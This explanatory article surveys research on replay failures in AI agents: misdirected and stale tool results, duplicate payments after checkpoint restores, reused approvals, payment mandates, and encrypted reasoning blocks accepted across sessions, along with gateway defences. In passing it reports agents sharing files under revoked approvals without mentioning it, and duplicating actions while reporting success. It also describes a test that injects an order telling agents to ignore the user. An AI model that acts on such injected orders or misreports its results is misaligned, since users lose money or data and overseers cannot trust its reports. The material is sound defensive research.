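An agent that does nothing makes no final-state error, so an agent can have a low error rate without finishing its task. The benchmark includes "clean" trials, with no replay, to measure how well agents normally do the work, but the researchers give no figures for them.

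### Eight models, three frameworks

ReplayBench has 19 scenarios, including payments, prescriptions, payroll, software releases and smart-home control, all with simulated tools. The main experiment used wrong-task replay in seven of them: email, calendars, file sharing, banking, identity management, cloud operations and security. The researchers ran eight models in each scenario with three agent frameworks (LlamaIndex, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK).

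This gives 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 configurations, usually with ten trials each. The mean final-state error rate was 64.9%, and in 64 configurations (38%) the agent got the final state wrong in every trial.

| Model | Mean error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9% | 0–4.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.9% | 12.4–32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% | 48.6–73.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.9% | 64.3–78.6% |
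| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3% | 73.8–92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 79.0–94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.3% | 83.8–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.7% | 93.3–99.5% |

With ten trials per configuration, Claude Opus 5's rate amounts to four errors in 210 trials, all in the security scenario.

The choice of model explained about 74% of the variation between configurations, the scenario 6% and the framework less than 1%. The frameworks' averages were close, at 0.607 for LlamaIndex, 0.655 for the OpenAI Agents SDK and 0.686 for LangGraph. But the framework could matter a great deal for a particular model and task. In the email scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash erred in none of the trials with LlamaIndex, 80% with LangGraph and 100% with the OpenAI Agents SDK.

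Ten trials give only a rough estimate of any single configuration's error rate. When the researchers ran four configurations for 30 trials each, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.80 to 0.93 for email and from 0.70 to 0.87 for file sharing, and stayed at 1.00 for calendars. Qwen3.8-Max, which had made no errors in ten file-sharing trials, made two in 30. The longer runs did not change which models were vulnerable and which were mostly not.

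### Whether the agents misread or obeyed

GPT-5.5's error rate showed no clear relationship with how similar the objects were. To test whether agents confuse similar names, the researchers gave it pairs of objects with nearly identical names, pairs of the same type, and pairs that were plainly different.

The similarity of the two tasks mattered in one scenario. In an email task, GPT-5.5 rejected an approval from a calendar task every time, although it usually accepted approvals from more similar tasks. But in file sharing, the result of a payee check, which has little to do with sharing files, led to an error in every trial. Zhi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

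The wording of the tasks may explain some of the errors. In one email case quoted in the study, the user tells the agent to verify attachment B and then act on "the current verified object". The user adds that if the check is still running and an approved object is already in view, "you may act now using that object_id". When the approval for attachment A then arrives, an agent that sends attachment A has arguably done what the user allowed.

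The opposite reading is also reasonable, since the user named attachment B and approval for a different file does not cover it. Claude Opus 5 made no errors in the email scenario, so a model can avoid the mistake despite the permission in the instruction. But a user who wanted care would be unlikely to write the instruction this way, and error rates might be lower without that permission. It is unclear how many of the other cases contain it.

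### What the figure of 0.989 covers

The study also gives a mean error rate of 0.989 "across the full benchmark". The appendix shows that this figure covers only GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex, not all eight models. The researchers tested this pair in 228 configurations, one for every combination of 19 scenarios, four types of replay and three delivery routes.

Three quarters of those configurations, 171 in all, used stale, duplicate or out-of-order results, and GPT-5.5 went wrong in every trial of them. On wrong-task replay its mean was 0.954, with exceptions only in email, file sharing and security. The 0.989 figure therefore describes one of the more vulnerable models, tested mostly on the types of replay that are hardest to notice. It is not directly comparable with 0.649, because more than the number of scenarios changed.

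Some evidence suggests that other models also handle stale, duplicate and out-of-order results badly. In the file-sharing scenario, the researchers tested these on all 24 combinations of eight models and three frameworks. The error rate was 1.0 in 22 combinations for stale results, 21 for duplicates and 21 for out-of-order results. Qwen3.8-Max accepted every result of these three types, although it had rejected every wrong-task result in its ten-trial file-sharing tests.

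Claude Opus 5 accounts for several of the exceptions, but it must have failed every stale-result trial in at least one of its three combinations, because only two combinations overall had failure rates below 1.0 on those trials.

These near-total failures are probably due more to missing information than to poor judgement. The agent receives an approval for the right report, and the standard tool result has no field showing how old it is. A careful person given the same approval might well share the report too. Bob had the same problem in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, because nothing in his ticket showed its age.

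### Adding a date or a notice

To test whether missing information was the problem, the researchers supplied it to GPT-5.5 in the file-sharing scenario. In one experiment, they added three fields to the replayed result: its age, a label for the period it came from, and the version of the data it described.

| Age of the result | Error rate with fields hidden | Error rate with fields visible |
|---|---|---|
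| Fresh | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Intermediate | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Very old | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In all of these trials, the result came from another task. A label marking it as fresh was therefore accurate but unhelpful, just as a nonce shows that a message is recent but not whom it concerns.

Even for very old results, the improvement comes from only four of the ten trials with visible fields. If the fields made no difference and four of the 20 trials with very old results would have avoided the error anyway, the chance of all four falling in the group with visible fields would be about 4%. The effect is probably real, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

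In another experiment, the researchers changed the circumstances after the approval. When the file's state changed but nobody told the agent that the approval was void, the error rate stayed at 1.0. In one such run, the agent could see that the state had changed and shared the file anyway. When a notice stated that the approval had been revoked, the rate fell to 0.2, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Two agents in ten still shared a file under a revoked approval, and one of them did not mention the revocation in its response.

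Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, found a related weakness in older models. They wrote conversations ending in a question that an agent could answer either from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again, and varied how much time had passed. People judged which response was better. They would presumably want a new lookup for a share price from an hour ago, but not for the radius of the Earth.

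Each model's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people thought it should and how often it refrained when people thought it shouldn't. A model that always calls the tool gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best score was just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none of the 18 models scored above 65%, and most of them just called tools more often, including when there was no need.

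Cheng and colleagues also read the reasoning of six models from the Qwen3 family and found that fewer than 4% of the traces contained a timestamp, although the models had that information. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time did little, whereas training small models on examples of good decisions helped a lot. Later models may have improved without such training, but the ReplayBench trials with visible dates suggest that GPT-5.5 still used the dates unreliably.

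### Agents that resist injected instructions

Developers have put much effort into training agents to resist prompt injection. Zhi and colleagues tested whether this training also protects agents against replay by comparing two versions of each case with LlamaIndex. In the replay version, the agent received the genuine result from another task. The injection version added one field to that result, containing an order to ignore the user and act on the other task's object.

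| Model | Email, replay | Email, injection | Files, replay | Files, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna has no injection score because none of its injection runs produced a valid trial, and the researchers rightly did not count the missing score as resistance.

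DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 resisted the injected instruction every time but often acted on the result when it came without one. In one pair of email runs, DeepSeek identified the injected instruction as illegitimate, refused it and tried to verify the right attachment again. In the run without the instruction, it sent the wrong attachment.

Both runs contained the misplaced approval. The obvious attack therefore made DeepSeek safer, probably by making it suspicious of the whole result. A genuine replay contains nothing to raise that suspicion. Because the injected order was obvious, the zeros in the table are not evidence that these models would resist a better disguised attack.

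### Three checks outside the model

Zhi and colleagues propose three defences that do not depend on the model's judgement. All three work at the gateway, the software that passes tool results to the model and the model's requests to the tools.

**Call-ID binding** gives every tool call its own identifier and attaches that identifier to the result. The gateway passes a result to the model only if its identifier matches the pending call. In the example with two orders, the status of order 1837 has the identifier of a call made in task A, so the gateway withholds it from the agent in task B.

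Developers already pair results with requests by ID, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* and OpenAI's *Function calling* instruct them to. But if their code takes an old result from a cache and labels it with the current request's ID, the IDs will still match. To be useful against replay, the ID has to come from the call that produced the result and stay with that result in storage. It also has to be unique across tasks, and MCP clients' request numbers were not.

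**One-shot tickets** let the result through but restrict what the agent can do with it. Each result comes with a ticket that authorizes one action in one session. When the agent asks to share a file or send an email, the gateway requires an unused ticket for that session and then cancels it. A result therefore can't authorize an action if it came from another session or has already been used to authorize one.

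**World-state epochs** give each object a number that increases whenever a relevant change occurs, such as a revocation, a cancellation or a completed action. If the approval for report-north dates from epoch 4 and someone then revokes it, the report moves to epoch 5. The gateway compares the two numbers and blocks the share. These epochs mark changes to an object, unlike epochs in remote attestation, which mark the passage of time. In this respect they resemble the hashes that Tiwari and colleagues use to detect that code has changed since it was tested.

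The researchers tested the defences with GPT-5.5 and LlamaIndex, using wrong-task replay for email and all four types for file sharing.

| Defence | Result reaches the model | Model requests a wrong action | Final-state errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 70–100% of trials | 70–100% of trials |
| Call-ID binding | Never | Never | None |
| One-shot tickets | Always | 90–100% of trials | None |
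| World-state epochs | Always | 80–100% of trials | None |

The study does not explain why epochs stopped wrong-task replays. If report-north has not changed since its approval, its epoch is still current, so a mistaken request to share it should pass. One sample result has an epoch label that appears to identify its case and object, so the labels may have tied results to tasks as well as to versions. A system whose epochs only counted changes might not get the same protection.

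The table also shows that tickets and epochs leave the agent misinformed. That may be acceptable if the gateway blocks every resulting action, but many tasks end in an answer to the user. Suppose a customer asks whether order 2941 has shipped, and the agent receives the status of order 1837. Answering the customer involves no action that needs a ticket, so the agent can give the wrong answer. Of the three defences, only call-ID binding keeps the misplaced result from reaching the model.

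### Why matching names is not enough

A simpler defence, similar to Lowe's repair of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, is to compare the object named in the result with the object of the current task. Zhi and colleagues also tried this, using a gateway that compared the names before delivering a result and again before carrying out an action.

The check stopped wrong-task replay completely. An approval for report-north never reached an agent that was working on report-south.

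The gateway let duplicates through in every trial. The agent had already shared report-north when the old approval arrived again. The name in the approval was correct and the gateway had no record of the first sharing, so it allowed a second. This may be harmless for a report, but the same mistake with a payment would charge someone twice.

Name matching also failed against stale and out-of-order results. The gateway accepted the forbidden action in all ten trials of each type. The researchers explain that the recorded error rate for these is zero because they reset the test environment before the final measurement.

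As a related precaution, OpenAI advises developers to have their software supply an order number it already knows instead of asking the model for it. An agent working on order 2941 then cannot cancel order 1837 by mistake. But it might still cancel order 2941 because of something it read about order 1837, since the precaution doesn't control which evidence the agent uses.

A fuller check would cover both the object and its history. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a design called EffectMatch that binds an approval to its source, the task, the current state, an expiry time and the specific request. If the state has changed or the approval has expired, the request fails. Otherwise, just before the action, the software takes a single indivisible step to mark the approval as used, so two programs cannot both use it. The design is close to combining tickets with epochs.

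### Limits of the evidence

The defences worked in every trial, but the trials covered only one model, one framework and two scenarios, with only one type of replay for email. More repetitions would add little, because the gateway applies fixed rules. It would be more informative to test cases where results are misdirected in ways the designers had not planned for.

The researchers also turned the replay off and let the agent obtain a new result and act on it. They report that the defences never blocked these legitimate actions. They did not test a case where the agent should have reused a stored result. Software stores tool results so that an agent can continue after an interruption without repeating every call, and a strict gateway might force agents to repeat slow or expensive calls, or block them from finishing. The problem becomes more complicated when software returns an agent to an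 earlier checkpoint.

Some agents also have several tasks open at once. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests agents that can switch tasks while they wait for a slow tool. Such an agent may legitimately receive a result about another order, so a gateway would have to record which task each call served.

The error rates are harder to interpret without figures for clean trials, because agents also make mistakes when nothing is replayed. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) studies cases in which an agent chooses the right tool but applies it to the wrong thing, such as rescheduling the wrong meeting. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found that Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of ordinary business tasks on a single attempt.

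This probably doesn't explain the wrong-task replay results, since an agent that has never encountered report-north would hardly share it by accident. It matters more for duplicates, because an agent might repeat an action unprompted. It also leaves open whether Claude Opus 5, which made very few errors in the main experiment, went on to do the work correctly or stopped.

Newer models are already in use. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* lists Opus 5 as the previous Opus model, and OpenAI's examples now use GPT-6 Astra. The tested models differed widely, so their successors could do much better or worse.

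The study measured wrong actions by agents and involved no human overseers. A reviewer reading the log of a wrong-task replay could notice an approval for report-north in a task about report-south. After a stale approval, however, the log would show approval for the right report and then the sharing of that report, just as it would if the agent had acted correctly. The reviewer would need a record of the revocation to notice the error.

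## Rewound agents: approvals and payments used twice

An AI agent can pay the same bill twice, or use a single-use approval twice, after its software returns it to a checkpoint. The checkpoint is a genuine record of the agent's earlier state, but it contains nothing the agent did afterwards. In ReplayBench, researchers gave an agent one out-of-place result, whereas after a return to a checkpoint the agent's whole history is out of date.

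### What a checkpoint restores

Long tasks get interrupted, and without a saved state the agent would have to start again. LangChain's documentation for LangGraph mentions two kinds of interruption, system failures and pauses for a person to step in. Users also return to checkpoints to undo a mistake or try a different approach.

Restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's conversation and saved data, but it cannot undo a sent email or a bank transfer. The rewind feature in ADK, Google's kit for building agents, restores the current session's state and leaves any outside systems to the developer. ADK keeps the rewound requests in its log but no longer sends them to the model, so the model has no record of them.

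Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. With made-up reference numbers, the sequence runs:

| Event | Transfer in the agent's history | Bob has received |
|---|---|---|
| The software saves a checkpoint | Not yet made | $0 |
| The agent sends $500 with reference 7f3a | Made | $500 |
| The agent crashes and the software restores the checkpoint | Not yet made | $500 |
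| The agent sends $500 with reference c2e9 | Made | $1,000 |

The agent behaves sensibly at every step, given what is in its history. Preventing the second payment requires a record that the restoration does not erase. The software tested in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) records each intended action before sending it and, if something fails, queries the outside service to find out what happened. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar system that never treats a timeout or a crash as evidence that an action did not happen.

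### How a server recognizes a repeated request

Banks and shops faced this problem long before AI agents. As with repeated requests in TLS, a sender that gets no answer cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique value that the sender attaches to a request and reuses if it repeats the request. The server stores the key with the result, and when the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of making another payment.

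A nonce has to be new every time, whereas an idempotency key works only if the sender reuses it when retrying a request. In the example, the transfer's reference was the key. The agent had generated 7f3a after the checkpoint, so the restoration erased it, and the bank had no reason to connect the new reference, c2e9, with the earlier payment.

A conventional program would also lose a random key it picked after its checkpoint. Such programs avoid this problem by saving the random value separately or by following fixed steps that produce the same request again. Zheng and colleagues argue that developers cannot count on a language model to reproduce the same request. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, tiny rounding differences in the GPU's arithmetic can change its output.

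Keys work much better when the agent still has its history. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services with network faults. When every action that changed something accepted a key, the agents used one in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the runs that still had a duplicate, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it tried again. Agents recovering from a crash seem to do worse. In the Rubicon experiment, cited in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), agents made up a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

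An agent could instead check the account before paying again. Li found that leading models told to act exactly once usually did this after losing a reply, and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of those runs. But if the first request was still in transit, the account showed no payment, and the same models repeated the payment or other action in 56% of runs.

Li also proves that checking cannot solve this unless the agent knows how long a request can take to arrive. If the first request is lost, the agent must eventually send another to finish its task. Suppose it does so after ten minutes. If the first request is only delayed and arrives after eleven minutes, the agent sees the same thing for the first ten, so it also sends another. Both requests then take effect, unless they have the same key, in which case only one does.

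A restored agent is less likely to check at all, because nothing in its history suggests that it has already tried to pay.

### Who should choose the key

The software could calculate the key from the request's contents, such as the amount and the recipient, so that the model cannot change the key by making up a new reference. But two identical requests are sometimes both legitimate, as when a tenant pays the same rent to the same landlord every month.

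Trofimov and Novikov examined this option using recorded runs in which an agent's code failed partway through and the agent rewrote it. They looked at 30 recoveries that had done harm, such as ordering something twice. A key based on the request's contents would have matched every harmful action to an earlier one in only 14 to 18 of them. In 30 runs, most of which had no harm to prevent, it would also have matched actions the task required. For example, after emptying a shopping cart, an agent may need to add the same product again.

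*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a more promising option, in which the developer names the action, for instance "refund for order 2941". The key then stays the same however the model words its request, and a refund for another order gets a different key. The developer has to choose the names well, because the software cannot recognize a repeat if the name changes with every attempt, and it refuses the second of two different actions that share a name.

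### Ten restored runs and ten duplicates

Zheng and colleagues tested restored agents in March 2026, using the coding assistant Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and simulated outside services. The simulated bank used reference numbers to detect duplicates. They placed a checkpoint just before the irreversible action, let the agent act, then restored it to the checkpoint and let it continue. All ten restored runs produced a duplicate, compared with none of the ten runs without a restoration.

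The comparison shows that the agents did not duplicate actions on their own. It does not separate the effect of the new reference from that of the lost history. That would require a third group of restored agents that kept their original reference. The study used only one model, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%. Its conclusion that agents "inevitably" produce different requests after a restoration is therefore too strong, although the mechanism is simple enough that other models would probably do the same if they had to make up a reference.

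The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and assistants. They listed at least 45 reported problems and found that none of the 12 ensured that a tool call takes effect exactly once. LangGraph ran tools again when it resumed a task, CrewAI sent emails a second time, and retries in the automation tool n8n led to repeated charges. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed the problem and acknowledged that the framework's architecture made it hard to fix.

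Some of these reports don't involve checkpoints. LiveKit, for example, ran tools twice because one of its features starts preparing a reply early. The survey is good evidence that repeated actions are a common complaint, but it gives no rate.

Trofimov and Novikov studied a related case, in which code fails after some of its actions have taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of such failures led to a harmful recovery (95% interval, 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample duplicated something, and the others deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one simulated shopping app, and many of the models were old, so the rate for current agents could be quite different.

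### An approval that comes back

Restoring an agent's earlier state can also return an approval that the agent has already used. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a token, a signed code that it may use once. The agent uses the token to delete the data. If the software then restores the state from just after the approval, the agent has the token again and no record of using it. It could use the token again to delete a second customer's data.

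Whether a used token works again depends on how the server checks it. The server accepted the used token in both attempts when it checked only the signature, but rejected every attempt when it kept a record of used tokens. Two attempts is a small sample, but the server follows a fixed rule, so more attempts would probably have given the same result.

The signature proves that the manager issued the approval, but it remains valid after the first deletion. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), which proposes a format for signed approvals, acknowledges this limit. Anyone can check such an approval offline, but only an online record kept where the action takes place can prevent a second use. The one-shot tickets tested in ReplayBench rely on such a record.

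The record of use must survive when a system is restored from a saved copy. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an operator restored the database.

The deletion example has a second fault, which is that the token worked for a customer the manager had never mentioned. If the token had named the first customer and the server had checked the name, the second deletion would have failed even without a record that the token had been used. Matching names would not have stopped the second $500 payment, just as it did not stop duplicates in ReplayBench.

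### A proposed defence that nobody has tested

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence called ACRFence, which records the agent's irreversible actions in a log kept outside the agent. After the agent is restored, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same thing as a logged action, ACRFence returns the stored result without acting again. If the two differ, for instance in the recipient, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns the agent about approvals that have already been used.

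The researchers did not implement or evaluate this defence. They chose a language model for the comparison so that developers would not have to describe every tool by hand, but they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could fool it.

A wrong match could be hard to notice. Suppose that, after being restored, the agent must make a legitimate second payment of $500 to Bob. If the comparing model classifies it as a repeat, the software returns the confirmation of the first payment, and the agent reports that it has paid. The defence would then have caused a replay itself, by attaching a genuine confirmation to a payment that never took place. The design in *Stop Means Stop* is safer here because it refuses a suspected duplicate with a visible error.

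### Payment mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets agents buy things using signed authorizations called mandates. A merchant or payment company can check who signed a mandate, whether anyone has altered it and whether it has expired.

In a February 2026 study, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay argue that these checks leave two gaps. Someone could use a mandate twice for the same purchase, or for a purchase it was not meant for. An agent might use a mandate twice by accident when it retries a request.

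Their proposed verifier closes the second gap with context binding. The signed mandate includes a hash of the details of the purchase:

H = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the items. The verifier recalculates the hash from the incoming request and rejects the mandate if the two hashes differ.

To address the first gap, each mandate contains a nonce, and the verifier records the nonces it has accepted. The verifier checks and marks each nonce in one indivisible step, as in the EffectMatch design for approvals.

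Lan and colleagues tested each measure alone and both together:

| What the verifier checks | Second use for the same purchase | Use for another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepts | Accepts |
| Context as well | Accepts | Rejects |
| Single use as well | Rejects | Accepts |
| Both as well | Rejects | Rejects |

Context binding cannot stop a mandate from being used twice for the same purchase, because every detail is still correct the second time. A record of used nonces can catch that reuse, but it cannot stop a mandate whose first use is with the wrong merchant, because the nonce is still unused.

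In the simulation, the basic verifier caught none of the misuses, and the full one caught all of them with no false alarms. These results confirm that the program follows its rules, and the researchers attribute the perfect score to fixed logic. The results do not measure how often people misuse mandates in practice. The verifier also cannot help if someone tricks an agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

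The measurements of time and memory are more informative. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. Roughly 2.5 milliseconds of this was spent checking the signature, which any verifier has to do. The register took up about 12 MB, but that test lasted only ten seconds. If the verifier keeps nonces for 60 seconds, as the researchers suggest, the register would need about six times as much memory under steady traffic at that rate, which is still little for a server.

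Lan and colleagues studied the first version of AP2. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2 added defences against replay in April 2026. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* now requires every payment mandate to refer to a particular checkout, which is a form of context binding.

The rules on single use are weaker for purchases made while the user is away. The user signs an "open" mandate that sets limits, such as one pair of shoes for under $100, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a specific pair. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the agent to try again until it has a receipt showing the first attempt was rejected. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, after a successful purchase the agent stores the receipt and narrows the open mandate, often so far that the agent cannot use that mandate again.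 Payment companies may, but need not, reject overlapping mandates.

This leaves much of the protection on the agent's side, where restoring a checkpoint could erase the receipt. The agent could then sign a second closed mandate with a new nonce, and a check against used nonces would not catch it. AP2 requires software to protect the receipts from the language model, and developers could also store them outside the checkpoint. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so it is unclear how developers will handle this.

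### Matching approvals with actions

An overseer who checks log entries one at a time can miss all of these failures. The bank's records show two ordinary transfers with different references, and the restored agent's history shows only one. ADK's full log would contain both transfers, but an overseer who sees only what the model sees would miss the first one.

The reused approval is just as hard to spot. With made-up numbers, the logs might contain:

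| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approvals | Manager grants approval 71 to delete customer 12's data |
| Actions | Agent deletes customer 12's data under approval 71 |
| Actions | Agent deletes customer 30's data under approval 71 |

The approval is genuine, and both deletions cite it. The overseer has to match the two logs to see that the agent used one approval twice and that the second deletion was for a customer the approval did not cover.

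AP2 makes some of this matching easier, because each receipt contains a hash of the mandate it was issued for. But if an agent signs two closed mandates under one open mandate, each can have its own correct receipt, so an auditor would also have to group the purchases by open mandate and compare the total with what the user allowed.

The agent's own report is little help in detecting duplicates. In Li's experiments, agents that had duplicated an action still reported success 90% of the time. Automated graders can miss duplicates too. According to Trofimov and Novikov, the Rubicon study found that the grader of τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, accepted a refund paid twice.

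Trofimov and Novikov tested a simple program that searches for repeated calls. It found 75% of the duplications in their sample but only 41% of all the harm, because a wrong order or deletion may not involve a repeated call. They recommend comparing the final state of the outside system with what the task required.

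## Encrypted reasoning records accepted outside their own session

An agent's saved conversation often includes an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which neither the customer nor an overseer can read. OpenAI and Anthropic give this copy to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported that both companies accepted these copies in conversations and accounts that had not produced them. Both companies have since documented stricter checks for their newer models.

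### Why the reasoning leaves the provider

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and providers keep this text private. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, any reasoning that customers can read is a summary written by a different model, and newer models return no readable reasoning by default.

The model still needs its full reasoning when a tool result arrives, because otherwise it would have to work out again why it called the tool.

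A provider that stores the conversation can restore the reasoning itself. But some customers do not allow storage, and in that case the service is stateless: the customer's software keeps the history and sends all of it with every request. OpenAI therefore includes encrypted reasoning in its stateless responses by default. The companies use different names for these records, but "block" will do for both. One exchange runs as follows:

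1. The software sends the user's question.
2. The model reasons about it and requests a tool. The provider returns the request together with an encrypted block.
3. The software runs the tool and sends back the conversation, the block and the result.
4. The provider checks that the block is genuine, decrypts it and gives the reasoning to the model, which carries on.

Resending a block is therefore normal, and the provider has to tell whether it was sent back to its own conversation or somewhere else.

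### What the signature proves

Anthropic puts the encrypted reasoning in a field called the signature, which is documented as a way to verify that Claude generated the block. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers older Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives the same purpose and doesn't mention any tie to a particular conversation.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green (2026) found no sign of a digital signature, despite the field's name. The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which hides the contents and lets anyone with the key detect a change. Only the provider can check a block, whereas anyone can check a digital signature with the signer's public key. An overseer with a saved transcript therefore can't read the block or confirm that it is genuine.

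The readable summary has less protection than the encrypted fields. Green could not alter those fields without causing an error, but could change everything around them. So a provider's acceptance of a block doesn't show that the summary stored next to it is the one the provider sent.

### What Green found

Green came across the blocks through a signature error while setting up an agent, and spent a weekend testing them. Changing a block always caused an error, but Green could resend an old block unchanged to the same session, a different session or a different account without one. OpenAI also accepted blocks from one of its models in a conversation with another of its models, while Anthropic's models were more restrictive. Green inferred that each provider was probably protecting all its customers' blocks with a single key.

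An accepted block might still have no effect, because the provider could decrypt it without showing it to the model. Most replayed blocks made no visible difference. In one example, however, GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number, and when Green put that block into a new session on another account, the same number appeared in the answer although nobody had asked for it. A nine-digit number is very unlikely to match by chance, so this example is good evidence that the model had read the block.

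OpenAI's design at the time may explain why the effect was so rare. According to the GPT-5.5-era version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the service ignored reasoning items that were irrelevant to the current tool calls. By default, GPT-5.5 also did not receive reasoning from earlier turns, whereas GPT-5.6 does. A misplaced block that passed the checks could therefore affect GPT-5.6 more.

Green gives no counts and makes only modest claims about the result. The models mostly obeyed instructions to keep information out of their answers, even after a block of encrypted reasoning had moved to a new session. Green also found that the length of the hidden reasoning, or the time it takes, can reveal something about its contents. Tying blocks to their sessions would not prevent this leak.

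OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the report, and Green's scripts reached the company too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Green considered Anthropic's decision reasonable but advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions or accounts. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found that the same design put the confidentiality of hidden reasoning at risk. According to a blog post of the same name by Willison (2026), the providers acknowledged this report, and the attacks no longer worked afterward.

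### An earlier check on organizations

Green's result for OpenAI is hard to reconcile with two reports of the opposite behaviour. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a February fault at LiteLLM, which makes software that spreads requests across several AI accounts. When a follow-up request went to an account in a different organization from the first, OpenAI's service rejected the block because its organization ID did not match. A user in *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, got the same error after switching from a ChatGPT login to a personal developer account.

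OpenAI was therefore checking the organization in at least some cases three months before Green's post. Green does not say whether the two accounts belonged to the same organization, which could explain the discrepancy. OpenAI might also have applied the check only to certain models or services.

Kankute and colleagues thought each organization had its own encryption key. The wording of the error suggests that the server could read the ID attached to the block and compare it with the requesting account's ID. A single shared key, which Green suspected, would make that possible.

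### Binding a block to its context

An authentic block can still be in the wrong place, like the reply that lacked Bob's name in Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol. To prevent this, the provider can calculate the block's check value from its context as well as its contents. In simplified form, the two versions are:

contents only: t = F(K, block)

contents and context: t = F(K, block ‖ H(conversation so far) ‖ account ‖ model)

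K is the provider's secret key, F produces the check value and H is a hash. When the block comes back, the provider recalculates t from the conversation, account and model in the new request. If any of them has changed, the new t differs from the original. The provider does not need to store anything for this, because the customer's software sends the whole conversation anyway.

Suppose an agent reasons that an invoice matches its order and is safe to pay. The table shows where that reasoning could reappear and still pass the check.

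| What the check value covers | What the provider can detect | What it would still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Block alone | Altered or invented reasoning | The block in any conversation, about any invoice |
| Block and account | Use by another customer | Another conversation in the same account |
| Block and model | Use with the wrong model | Another conversation with the same model |
| Block and position | A block moved within its conversation | The same position in another conversation |
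| Block and everything before it | Another conversation, or a changed history | An exact copy of the history |
| All of these | All of these changes | The same history, restored in the same account with the same model |

The last row matters for agents that return to a checkpoint. If the agent paid the invoice after the checkpoint and then returned to it, the block with the reasoning that the invoice is safe to pay still matches the restored history exactly. As with single-use approvals, detecting a second use would require a record outside the conversation, and stateless services are designed to avoid keeping one.

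### What stricter binding costs

Customers have good reasons to move blocks or change what comes before them. A developer may want to go back to the tenth turn of a conversation and try two continuations. A check on the preceding conversation allows this if the first ten turns stay the same. Binding each block to a unique session number could prevent it, because the second continuation might count as a new session.

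Editing the history is harder. Many agents replace the old turns of a long conversation with a summary, and others insert reminders or change the list of tools partway through, all of which can invalidate later blocks. Anthropic's help article, also called *Preserved thinking*, acknowledges that such changes have legitimate uses and suggests that summarizing old turns is probably the most common reason customers need to change their software. The company now offers ways to summarize a conversation or change its tools without breaking the check.

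Switching accounts or models also causes errors. In LiteLLM, first requests worked but follow-ups failed intermittently. If the software chose at random among four accounts in different organizations, three quarters of follow-ups would go to the wrong one. LiteLLM fixed this by labelling each block with the account that produced it and sending only requests containing such blocks back to that account. Keeping each user on one account would also have prevented the errors, but that user's other requests could not have used spare capacity on other accounts. The first version of LiteLLM's fix missed streamed responses, and Kankute and colleagues corrected this in March.

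Customers also relied on moving encrypted reasoning blocks between cloud platforms. In January 2026, some who did so with Claude received signature errors, although each platform worked normally by itself. In its incident notice, *Elevated errors* (2026), Anthropic told customers not to mix traffic between its own service and those of Amazon and Google until it had fixed the fault.

### What the current documentation states

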